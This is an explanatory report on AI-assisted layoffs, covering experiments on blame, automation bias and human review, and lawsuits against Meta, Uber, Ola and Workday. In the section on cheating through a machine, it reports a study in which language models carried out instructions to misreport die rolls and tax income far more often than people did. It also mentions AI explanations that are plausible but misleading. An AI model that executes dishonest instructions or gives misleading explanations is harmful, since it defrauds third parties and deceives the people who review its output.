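Ratings of fairness don't necessarily predict what people do. In Strobel's own experiment, workers chose how much effort to put in for a bonus. A manager either judged their performance afterwards or set a threshold in advance, which an automated process then applied. Workers rated the two processes as equally fair and trustworthy, but put in less effort under the automated one. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) say the evidence on how workers respond to AI managers is mixed, partly because experiments have been unrealistic.

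### From scenarios to real layoffs

The result most likely to apply to layoffs is that people still blame the employer when an AI makes the decision. This held in hiring and in two sets of hospital scenarios, and people have at least as much reason to blame the employer for a layoff, since the company decided to cut jobs in the first place. Workers' doubts about whether an algorithm understands their work probably apply too, because Newman and colleagues included layoffs in their tests.

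The fairness gap was several times smaller among university staff considering their own employer than among online participants considering "Company X". The wording and the decisions also differed, so realism may not be the only reason, but it would be unwise to expect the larger gap in an actual workplace.

The bank studies apply less well to real layoffs. Their participants learned that an investigation had confirmed an error and traced it to a team of two. After a real layoff, workers rarely know whether there was an error. Xsolla's employees hadn't known that a system was scoring them, and the people dismissed from the health department could see mistakes in their notices but not who had made them. Workers who can't tell what the software did are likely to blame whoever they can see, possibly the manager who delivered the news. None of these experiments gave participants so little information,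 or had them choose among an executive, a line manager, a personnel department and a vendor.

The puzzle game resembles a layoff even less. The harm was a missed bonus, the mistake was honest, and the people involved would not have to work together the next day.

Attitudes may also have changed since the puzzle and dismissal experiments, which date from 2018 and 2019, when few participants would have used anything like a current AI model. If Nyilasy and colleagues are right that people excuse an AI because it seems to have little freedom, people may excuse AI systems less as those systems act more independently. The researchers suggest that the effect might even reverse when an AI has broad authority of its own.

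Researchers can study real layoffs experimentally. For *Measuring Indirect Effects of Unfair Employer Behavior on Worker Productivity* (2017), economists set up a call centre, hired people for two shifts and laid off some of them before the second. The productivity of those who stayed fell by 12 percent compared with the control groups. No algorithm was involved, but researchers could easily adapt the design by telling some workers that a manager had chosen whom to lay off and others that a program had.

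## Experiments on managers who decide with a machine's help

A manager who uses a program to plan a layoff can misuse it by having it do something she would be ashamed to do openly, or by accepting a bad recommendation without checking it. Employers rely on human review to catch bad recommendations, meaning that a person checks the output before anyone acts on it. Researchers have studied these problems with dice games, loans and job applications rather than layoff lists.

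### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each one, earning as many cents as the number they reported. They could report a higher number than they had seen. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report for them.

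| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Personally | Every report matched the roll | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | Every rule matched the roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data for the program to learn from | Choosing the honest set out of three | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | Choosing "maximize accuracy", one end of a seven-position dial | about 15% |

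In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lying to the program without plainly telling it to lie, as they would by writing "if the die shows 1, report 6".

The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates how many people meant to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who picked a position at random would have counted as honest 14 percent of the time. Someone who chose the middle position as a sensible compromise counted as a partial cheat. The example data are a better test because participants could look at sample reports before choosing. Only about half chose the honest set.

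An employer can instruct layoff software in similar ways. To penalise parental leave in a weighted spreadsheet, someone has to enter a month of leave as zero output. A manager who instead gives a system a goal, such as keeping "the most committed people", never has to mention leave.

Managers who use a chatbot give it written instructions. Köbis and colleagues tested this in a third study, in which 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and an AI. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules. Participants did not ask the AI to cheat significantly more than they asked the human to. In a similar game about tax, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, participants wanted the AI to declare 82.9 percent of their income and the human to declare 85.0 percent. Putting a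 request into words seems to restrain people more than setting a dial does, whether the request goes to a human or an AI.

The larger difference was in how people and models responded to the instructions. When participants asked for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time. Across the dice and tax games, people in the same role carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of such instructions, although they earned more by complying. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the instruction reduced the models' compliance most. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had much less effect, and all the models except GPT-4 still usually cheated.

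These models are now old, and in tests by Nghiem and colleagues, newer ones were often much better at avoiding unlawful interview questions. But the human refusals are still relevant to layoffs. If a manager tells a personnel clerk to move a pregnant employee into the bottom twelve, the clerk might refuse, or at least ask why. If a program does the clerk's work, the manager no longer has to persuade anyone.

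There is less evidence that simply sharing a decision with a machine makes people more selfish. *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018) tested this in the money-sharing game mentioned earlier, in which players felt about as guilty with a machine partner as with a human one. A player could split money equally, with €10 for everyone, or take €12 and leave another person €2. Some players decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second person or with a computer that copied the choices of earlier human players, and the selfish split went ahead only if both chose it. Selfish choices were least common among players who decided alone, more common with a computer and most common with another person, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With about 60 deciders in each arrangement, only a difference of about 18 percentage points or more would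 have been significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Other experiments had mixed results. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people dividing $10 could involve ChatGPT in the decision. About 35 percent did, although it took longer, and they gave significantly less to the other person. But participants chose whether to involve it, so those who already meant to give little may have been more likely to do so. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a group game, but it also cites work by Cohn and others in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person.

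AI advice can also encourage misconduct. In *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), people who received no advice reported an average die roll of 4.22, well above the 3.5 expected from honest reporting. AI-generated advice to lie raised the average to 4.99, while advice to be honest left it at 4.22. A manager who wants a particular person on the layoff list might similarly welcome a recommendation to cut that person and ignore a warning against it.

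### Following bad advice

An honest manager can still show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine. The same manager can make both errors, accepting some bad recommendations and overriding some good ones.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, found that online volunteers closely followed a racially biased AI. The 528 volunteers each chose three of five men to interview for jobs such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper. Four of the men had similar qualifications; two were White and two were from one other racial group. The fifth man had experience in a different occupation. Participants had four minutes to read everything before the résumés disappeared and they had to submit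 their choices.

Without AI advice, or with advice that recommended one man from each racial group, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the simulated AI recommended only White men or only men from the other group, participants favoured the recommended group 85 to 91 percent of the time. When the AI showed less extreme bias, which the researchers based on tests of real models, participants' choices matched it almost exactly. Participants' hiring experience made no significant difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor often shifted their choices towards them.

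However, participants could accept the advice without choosing a worse candidate. The four qualified men were about equally good, so using the AI to break a tie was defensible each time, and the discrimination was visible only across many choices. Participants also seem to have read carelessly. In 345 of 2,300 trials they picked the unqualified fifth man, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers excluded those trials. The study is therefore better evidence about close calls, which are common near the cutoff in layoffs, than about obvious errors.

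*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found that professionals were much less willing to follow the AI. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from personnel and half from banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed.

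A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very often. Even when the AI graded an applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice. Yet their distrust didn't stop the discriminatory AI from affecting their choices, even after an explicit warning. Professionals without AI favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men.

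The professionals showed less automation bias than the volunteers, but they also had money at stake, a warning, and a grade for each of the applicant's traits, any of which could account for the difference. In a separate study of recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that a good AI could make them careless, and called this "falling asleep at the wheel". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports that experienced recruiters in that study benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a better one.

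*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises research by Agarwal and others in which radiologists made the opposite mistake and gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions failed to improve their average performance. An employer therefore can't know whether its managers trust software too much or too little without checking how often they override it and whether they are right to.

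### Whether people and AI decide better together

A manager using AI could produce a better layoff list than she would alone, but a worse one than the AI would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people using AI with people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured the differences with Hedges' g, an effect size that can be read like the d in the blame experiments.

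On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as in choosing whom to lay off, the combination also did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27).

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI outperformed people, their involvement made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

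| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a company that buys layoff software because its managers choose badly would be relying on managers who are also likely to be bad at noticing the software's mistakes.

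Most of the AI in those experiments made predictions or classifications rather than generating text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier one. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This shortfall is larger than the earlier one, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that the shortfall has grown.

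AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, so some figures may be wrong. But the two analyses used almost entirely separate sets of experiments and reached the same overall result, so errors in either one are unlikely to explain it. Neither analysis shows that managers should stop reviewing layoff lists. The experiments measured performance on tasks the researchers chose, while an employer may also need a person who can explain the decision and add information the software lacks.

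### What makes review work

The clearest evidence that review can help comes from recruiters doing their ordinary work. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. A program recommended 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could review the recommendations before searching the database themselves, or skip them.

The researchers divided the rate at which women were among the chosen candidates by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment. These are the averages for the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommendations:

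| Candidates | Women's rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The program's top recommendations | 0.71 |
| Those recruiters contacted from its list | 0.79 |
| Those recruiters found afterwards and contacted | 0.88 |
| Everyone they contacted | 0.85 |

Recruiters who skipped the recommendations had a ratio of 0.81. They chose which vacancies to handle that way, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the type of job. The figures in the table are more convincing because they come from the same vacancies. Review reduced the program's imbalance, and the recruiters' own searches reduced it further.

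Kaya works for Jobindex, which has an interest in the result. The study measured gender balance, not whether the recruiters found the best candidates. The recruiters also couldn't see candidates' names, photographs or gender, whereas a manager reviewing a layoff list usually knows everyone on it, including their ages and family circumstances, and likes some of them more than others.

**Independent information.** The Jobindex recruiters could look beyond the program's list, which may be why their review helped. In Gaudeul's experiment, the researchers deliberately showed professionals the same facts about each applicant that the AI could use, so the professionals had nothing to add. In interviews afterwards, professionals said their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, which they had no chance to do in the experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did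 better together when they handled different parts of a task, which fits this explanation. However, no experiment here gave extra information to some reviewers and not others.

Wilson's volunteers had less than a minute for each résumé, a limit the researchers chose to resemble real screening. At Jobindex, the gender balance improved at each stage, from the candidates recruiters saw, to those whose details they opened, to those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny, although recruiters may also have been trying to produce a balanced list. Neither study varied the time available, so they don't show how much more time a reviewer needs.

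Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers. People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone when people received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers (g = 0.30), but worse when they received explanations without the correct answers (g = −0.31).

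The studies compared here differed in other ways, and none varied feedback experimentally. The estimate of 0.30 is also uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. But the pattern makes sense, because an explanation can make a recommendation more persuasive, while only the outcome shows whether the reviewer should have believed it. Without outcomes, a manager could easily accept the kind of plausible but misleading explanation that Arcuschin and colleagues found.

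The professionals in Gaudeul's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also said in interviews that they represented their employer's interests and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Only telling reviewers to "use judgment" might therefore change little. A specific instruction can work better. In Nghiem and colleagues' test, personnel professionals chose far fewer unlawful interview questions after reading a short reminder of the relevant laws.

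A manager could write down her own list of people to lay off before seeing the software's. The employer could then see how often the recommendation changed her mind, and she would have to notice where the two lists disagreed. None of these experiments tested the idea. Gaudeul's came closest. Professionals in that study stated which traits they preferred before choosing between applicants, but everyone did this, including the group without AI, so the study can't show whether it helped. Even if writing a list first reduced automation bias, a manager might defend her list out of pride.

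An employer could require managers to give a reason for accepting each name as well as for rejecting one, so that agreeing with the software would no longer be the easier choice. The federal process, by contrast, required agencies to explain only the probationary employees they wanted to keep. None of these studies tested requiring reasons for both either, and a manager in a hurry could copy the software's explanation. It might be better to require managers to cite one relevant fact that the software did not have.

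### Review of a typical layoff list

A typical layoff meets the condition of independent information fairly well. A line manager often knows that an employee was on leave, took the hardest cases or trained half the team, and the score may not reflect any of this. Personnel staff and lawyers also check for different problems, so the work is already divided. The people with this knowledge need to see the list before it is final, but in the sequence advisers usually recommend, managers supply ratings early and lawyers review the result late.

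Reviewers usually have the authority to change a name, but a fixed savings target makes this harder than it was for the recruiters. A Jobindex recruiter could contact an extra woman without dropping anyone. If the insurer must cut twelve claims handlers, a manager who takes one off the list has to add another and justify that choice to someone who would otherwise have kept their job, which is more unpleasant than accepting the software's list.

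Managers often have little time, although their employer can give them more. Spending 15 minutes on each of the insurer's sixty handlers would take 15 hours, or about two working days. An employer can spare that time for a decision that ends twelve people's jobs, but the health department allowed one weekend to check the data behind about 10,000 notices.

Few layoffs seem to include a judgment that a manager recorded independently of the software. Managers write performance ratings before the software ranks anyone, but those ratings usually go into the score, so a manager whose ratings match the list may only be seeing her own opinion again. The usual process also doesn't require her to justify agreeing with the list. A legal duty to review the output, such as the one in California's SB 947, doesn't by itself ensure that she records an independent judgment or justifies her agreement.

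Feedback is the hardest condition to meet. An employer can see how the workers it kept perform, but it never learns how the workers it dismissed would have done. It may find out that it broke the law only if someone sues, perhaps years later. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a related problem in hiring, where people can disagree about what outcome would have been fair, and so about whether the AI unduly influenced the reviewer. Most managers also take part in few layoffs, so they get little practice. An employer could partly make up for this by giving managers old or invented layoff lists with deliberate errors, such as a worker's leave counted as zero output, and telling them afterwards which errors they missed.

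## Workers' challenges in court and arbitration

A worker who suspects that software unfairly put her on a layoff list has to find out how her employer made the list, and then persuade someone with the power to provide a remedy. Employees of Meta, drivers for Uber and Ola, and a job applicant who blames Workday's software for his rejections have gone to court over automated decisions. Unions have filed grievances as well as lawsuits.

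### The lawsuit against Meta

In April 2026 Meta announced it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, while spending more on AI. It cut off the affected employees' access to its systems on 20 May but kept them on the payroll until 22 July or later. Twenty-six of them sued anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July.

The wave of employment lawsuits over AI that commentators predicted has yet to arrive. Wiessner, in *Analysis-Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is*, explains that workers rarely know how their employers used AI, and many have signed away the right to sue. Wiessner reports that the Meta employees' lawsuit appears to be the first to challenge a major American company's alleged use of AI in layoffs.

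All 26 Meta employees in the suit had taken or sought protected leave, or had asked for a disability accommodation, in the previous two years. *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers on medical* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reports that eight are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four are men who took parental leave. Another woman had cared for a family member and later took bereavement leave.

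The workers allege that Meta did not rely on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", in the complaint's words, which Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes. They say it scored and ranked people with several internal systems, which Sellers lists:

- Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model;
- "second brain" agents, which employees had trained on their own messages and documents;
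- a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email;
- dashboards showing how many tokens each employee used (tokens are the units of text that AI models process, so the count measures how much someone uses AI tools);
- AI-assisted performance reviews.

According to the complaint, Meta introduced the monitoring behind the productivity score earlier in 2026. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) reports that an engineer, rather than a senior leader, announced the monitoring in an internal post that few people were likely to notice, and that at least some teams never saw a request for consent.

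The workers mainly allege that Meta kept these systems running while people were on leave. An employee at home with a newborn types nothing on a company laptop and uses no tokens, so her scores fall. The workers say Meta never corrected for this before using the scores to choose people for layoffs. If they are right, Meta counted leave as working time with no output.

The workers bring 21 claims under federal law and the laws of several states. Some rest on the Family and Medical Leave Act, the main federal law on protected leave, and others allege disparate impact. Women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave than men, so a process that records absence as poor performance would penalize them more often.

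Meta replied with a sworn statement from Linh Doan, a personnel director. According to Sellers, Doan said that human business leaders made the selections using documented, neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, length of service, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. She also said that AI made none of the decisions and that Meta selected none of the 26 because of leave or disability.

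These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Human leaders could have made every selection from performance ratings, and those ratings could have been lower for people whose reviews treated leave as low output. Meta says it did not use employees' AI usage to choose whom to lay off or to review their performance. But Doan's statement, as reported, leaves open whether other activity data or AI review tools affected the ratings, so leaders could have relied on ratings that depended on productivity scores they never saw.

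The workers may not need to prove that AI chose anybody. If taking leave lowered a worker's rating and she lost her job because of that rating, Meta could have broken the law even if a manager had calculated the rating by hand. The allegations about AI explain how leave counted against workers, but to prove them, the workers would have to show how Meta's internal software contributed to a decision they did not witness. One plaintiff's allegation needs no evidence about software. He says a manager discouraged him from taking medical leave and warned that it would get him selected for the coming layoffs.

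### Why the judge refused to stop the layoffs

Judge William Orrick ruled on 17 July, four days after the workers sued. They had asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure to keep them employed, and for a preliminary injunction, which would last longer. Either would have applied only until arbitrators decided their individual claims, so Orrick's ruling would not settle whether Meta had broken the law.

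A judge considering such an order weighs four things: whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, whether they face harm that a later award can't repair, which side would suffer more, and the public interest. Orrick found "serious questions going to the merits" but did not find that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The two sides' sworn statements conflicted, and nobody had yet tested Meta's account through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. Federal courts in the western states sometimes accept serious questions as enough, but only when the hardship falls much more heavily on the plaintiffs, and Orrick found that it did not.

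Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, a law firm's summary of the order, lists five harms that the workers called irreparable: the loss of subsidised health insurance, leave time, unvested shares, visas and immigration status, and any chance to undo the layoff once it was final. Orrick thought arbitrators could use damages, back pay or similar remedies to make up for all of these except the loss of immigration status.

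At the hearing, the workers' lawyer, Barbara Cowan, had told Orrick there was "no do-over for bonding with a new baby". Erin Connell, representing Meta, answered that the workers would lose their employer's subsidy for health insurance, not the insurance itself, and could recover the money if they won. Cowan was right that money can't give a parent those weeks back. But Orrick was following earlier rulings, including ones involving Hawaiian Airlines and the University of Arizona. If a court treated lost pay and insurance as irreparable, it would have to halt many disputed dismissals before anyone had examined the evidence.

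Four of the 26 hold work visas that Meta sponsors. After their jobs end, they have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave the country, and they can't work in the meantime. For someone whose job ended on 22 July, the 60 days would end around 20 September, probably long before an arbitrator decided anything. Orrick wrote that these conditions "likely constitute irreparable harm". MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026) quotes his more general statement that he did not find the plaintiffs had suffered or would suffer such harm, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about the visa holders.

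He dealt with the conflict by ordering Meta to explain how and why it had selected the four employees on visas, as Chowdhury (2026) reported on 21 July in *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US*. The order gave them a better chance of an individual explanation than the other 22 had, but only because the four might have to leave the country. Nothing in the reported order suggests that their selection looked more suspicious than anyone else's.

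Orrick also said he could reconsider if the workers produced evidence about "whether and how AI was used in an improper manner". Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that at the next hearing, on 24 August, Orrick considered an injunction unlikely, was not persuaded by the record that the workers would probably win, and thought their claims better suited to arbitration. None of these rulings or remarks establishes whether Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off.

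### Evidence only the employer has

Orrick wrote in his July order that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened." He said he had to take Meta at its word because they could offer nothing to rebut it.

Even the claim that the layoffs fell disproportionately on people who took leave depends on figures that Meta holds. If the 8,000 jobs cut were about a tenth of the workforce, Meta had around 80,000 employees. If 8,000 of those employees had taken protected leave in the past two years, a layoff that ignored leave would still have cut about 800 of them, so 26 such workers don't show that leave counted against anyone.

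Now suppose Meta had cut 1,200 of the 8,000, or 15 percent, compared with about 9.4 percent of everyone else. A z test would give about 16, far more than chance could plausibly produce. A personnel analyst with the leave records and the layoff list could do this calculation in minutes, but a worker who has neither can't do it. The written disclosure for older workers who sign a waiver wouldn't help much, because it doesn't cover leave.

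Disparate impact law also normally requires a worker to identify the particular practice that caused the unequal result. Since 1991 the federal statute has let her challenge the whole process if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis. A mixture of activity scores, AI-assisted reviews and managers' opinions might well qualify, but to prove that, she would need to know how they were combined.

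Colleagues might know how the layoffs were decided. The Meta workers' lawyers said the company "holds virtually all the relevant information" and publicly asked current and former employees to contact them. However, people who are laid off often sign agreements that restrict what they can say. TechRadar's *Court rules Meta's mass layoff severance agreements were illegal* reports that Andrew Gollin, a judge at the National Labor Relations Board, found that the confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses in Meta's 2022 agreements violated employees' rights. He ordered Meta to remove the clauses and tell the affected employees about the ruling. This makes it easier for ordinary employees to share what they know, but federal labour law generally doesn't protect supervisors, who are the most likely to have taken part in the layoff decisions.

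### What arbitration changes

In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides a dispute instead of a judge or jury. Most workers at large American companies have signed agreements that require arbitration. Meta's agreements require each employee to bring a separate case, so the 26 workers can't lead a class action on behalf of everyone Meta laid off. They could go to court only because the agreements make an exception for temporary orders. Companies typically use that exception to stop someone from taking trade secrets or clients to a competitor.

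Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, which could matter to someone who has just lost her salary. She can still win damages or back pay, and she may learn more in arbitration than the Meta workers have so far learned in court. Orrick pointed out that those workers could request an independent audit of Meta's layoff decisions in arbitration. A competent auditor with access to the ratings, leave records and activity scores could settle most of what the two sides dispute.

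The public might never see the result, because the proceedings are confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who is not involved in the case, told Wiessner that even someone who proved that a system discriminated would "have no way of sharing that information with other employees". This is a bigger problem with software than with a manager who held a grudge against one employee, because evidence that a program recorded leave as zero output could help everybody it scored.

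Separate cases also repeat the cost of investigating the scoring system. In a class action, an expert could examine it once for the whole class, but in 26 arbitrations the workers might have to prove the same facts 26 times, and the arbitrators could reach different conclusions from similar evidence.

Employers also bear some of the cost of arbitrating workers' claims one by one. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and laid off much of its staff, former employees alleged that the company had targeted people by race, sex, age or disability. Bloomberg Law's *X Stuck Paying Fees to Arbitrate With Laid Off Twitter Workers* (2025) reports that the company, now called X, asked a court to make the workers pay more of the arbitration fees. The judge refused to intervene, so X still had to pay most of the initial fees, as the arbitration organisation had directed. Large numbers of individual claims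 can therefore put financial pressure on an employer to settle, but that pressure doesn't reveal how the employer chose whom to lay off.

An arbitration agreement doesn't keep every claim out of court. Kim (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Arbitrate Suit Alleging Bias Against White Workers* that a California state judge refused to send a former Meta engineer's discrimination suit to arbitration. A government agency can sue despite an employee's agreement because the agency never signed it, as the Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* in 2002. It can also demand an employer's records. But workers can't make an agency take their case, and according to Ortutay and Olson, the EEOC has dropped some workers' cases as part of its retreat from enforcing disparate impact law.

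### Uber, Ola and the question of real human involvement

Drivers in Europe had more success getting information. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged suspected fraud. The drivers were accused of misconduct rather than laid off, and their employment status had long been disputed. Still, they lost their work because of an automated process and couldn't see the reasons for the decision.

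With support from a British drivers' union, the drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. They relied on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain had kept its own version after leaving the EU. The regulation entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them and to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. The drivers' right to an explanation therefore depended on whether a person had really taken part in the decisions about them.

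Uber said that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases before it closed the drivers' accounts. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before the decision.

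The Dutch appeal judges required the company to substantiate its claim of human review, since it knew what its reviewers had done. But Orrick accepted a company's sworn account because the workers couldn't contradict it. This is partly because he ruled within a week of the lawsuit, while the Dutch case had gone through two courts. Even at trial, though, an American worker would normally carry the burden of proof, although she could use discovery to get evidence from the company.

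The same questions would be useful in a layoff. Suppose a personnel manager at the insurer approves the twelve names that a program recommended. To judge whether her review was real, a court could ask what she knew about claims handling, what records she looked at besides the score, and whether anyone heard from the handlers before the list became final. The opposing accounts of Amazon's warehouse firings and of the MAC make-up artists' video interviews, a dispute that ended in a settlement, did not answer these questions.

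In related rulings the same day, the Amsterdam court also considered how Uber set prices and allocated trips, and how Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company then operating in Britain, profiled its drivers. Ola gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile. The companies argued that explaining their systems would expose trade secrets or help people cheat. The court ruled that this did not justify withholding everything, and required the companies to give drivers enough information to understand the main factors behind the decisions and check whether their data were correct.

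The drivers won the order but did not immediately get a satisfactory explanation. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied properly and held it liable for €584,000 in accumulated penalties.

The method has two weaknesses for laid-off workers. First, a company that adds real human review may no longer have to explain the automated logic in the same way, although many workers would consider that review an improvement. Second, a driver accused of fraud mostly needs to know what the company thinks he did, but a worker on a layoff list also needs to know how she compared with the people who stayed. Her own data won't show that comparison, and her colleagues have privacy rights too.

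### Whether the vendor can be liable

Mobley v. Workday tests whether workers can sue the company that made the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruiting software, and none hired him. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

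American discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday wasn't going to employ Mobley. He first argued that it acted as an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin rejected that, but in July 2024 she let him proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers. The statutes count an employer's agents as employers, and courts had already applied this to outside firms to which employers delegated their traditional functions. Rejecting applicants is such a function, and Mobley alleged that Workday's software performed part of it by recommending some candidates and screening out others.

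Mobley said he received one rejection in the middle of the night, less than an hour after applying. Lin thought this supported an inference that software had made the decision. The speed of the rejection doesn't prove that the software discriminated, since an automatic filter for a required licence would be just as quick. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on disparate impact.

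Her ruling, like the early one in the health department lawsuit, took the allegations as true, so it didn't establish that Workday is an agent or that its tools are biased. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which others can choose to join, for applicants aged 40 and over whom the tools had allegedly disadvantaged since September 2020. That group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Workday was still contesting the case when Wiessner described it in July 2026.

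Mobley did not face the arbitration agreements that blocked Meta's employees. Workday has none with people who apply for jobs at its customers, so he can join with other applicants and seek evidence in open court. Laid-off workers who sued a vendor would be in a weaker position, because they usually have an arbitration agreement with their employer, and courts sometimes let a company's agent use the company's arbitration clause. A worker who proved that the vendor was her employer's agent might therefore help the vendor move the case into arbitration.

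If Lin's reasoning holds and other courts extend it to layoffs, a vendor's liability would depend partly on what its software did. A vendor whose model examined sixty claims handlers and recommended laying off twelve would closely resemble Workday as Mobley describes it. A vendor whose program only sorted them by weights the insurer had entered would have a good defence, because the insurer made the judgments. The developer of an underlying AI model is even further removed from the layoff decisions. In Meta's case there may be no separate vendor to sue, because the systems the workers describe were mostly internal.

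### Unions and requests for data

A union can help an employee investigate and challenge her layoff. Union contracts often specify how an employer must choose people for a layoff, and the union can file a grievance if the employer breaks those rules. If the two sides can't agree, the dispute usually goes to an arbitrator they both helped select, who can often order the employer to give the employee her job back. This differs from the arbitration that Meta's workers face because the union represents everyone under the contract and can use what it learns in the next case.

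American employers also have to give a union information that is relevant to a grievance. The Supreme Court limited this duty in *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979). The company had passed over union members for better jobs because they did badly on aptitude tests. It gave the union studies of the tests' validity and offered the scores of any employee who consented, but the union wanted the tests themselves and everyone's scores. The court held that the company did not have to give the tests directly to the union, or release scores linked to named employees without their consent.

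A union that challenged a layoff score could expect a similar argument. The union would have a good claim to the criteria, the weights and anonymised results, which would be enough to detect a penalty for taking leave like the one the Meta workers allege. An employer might resist handing over the model or colleagues' scores with names attached. The bigger limitation is that only about 6 percent of American private-sector workers belong to a union.

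Teachers in Houston won a change in how their employer used a scoring system, although they never saw how it worked. The school district rated them with a "value-added" model, which estimates a teacher's effect by comparing pupils' test results with statistical predictions, and used the ratings in decisions about ending contracts. The software company SAS calculated the ratings and treated the details as trade secrets. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, found that teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores. He let their constitutional due process claim go to trial.

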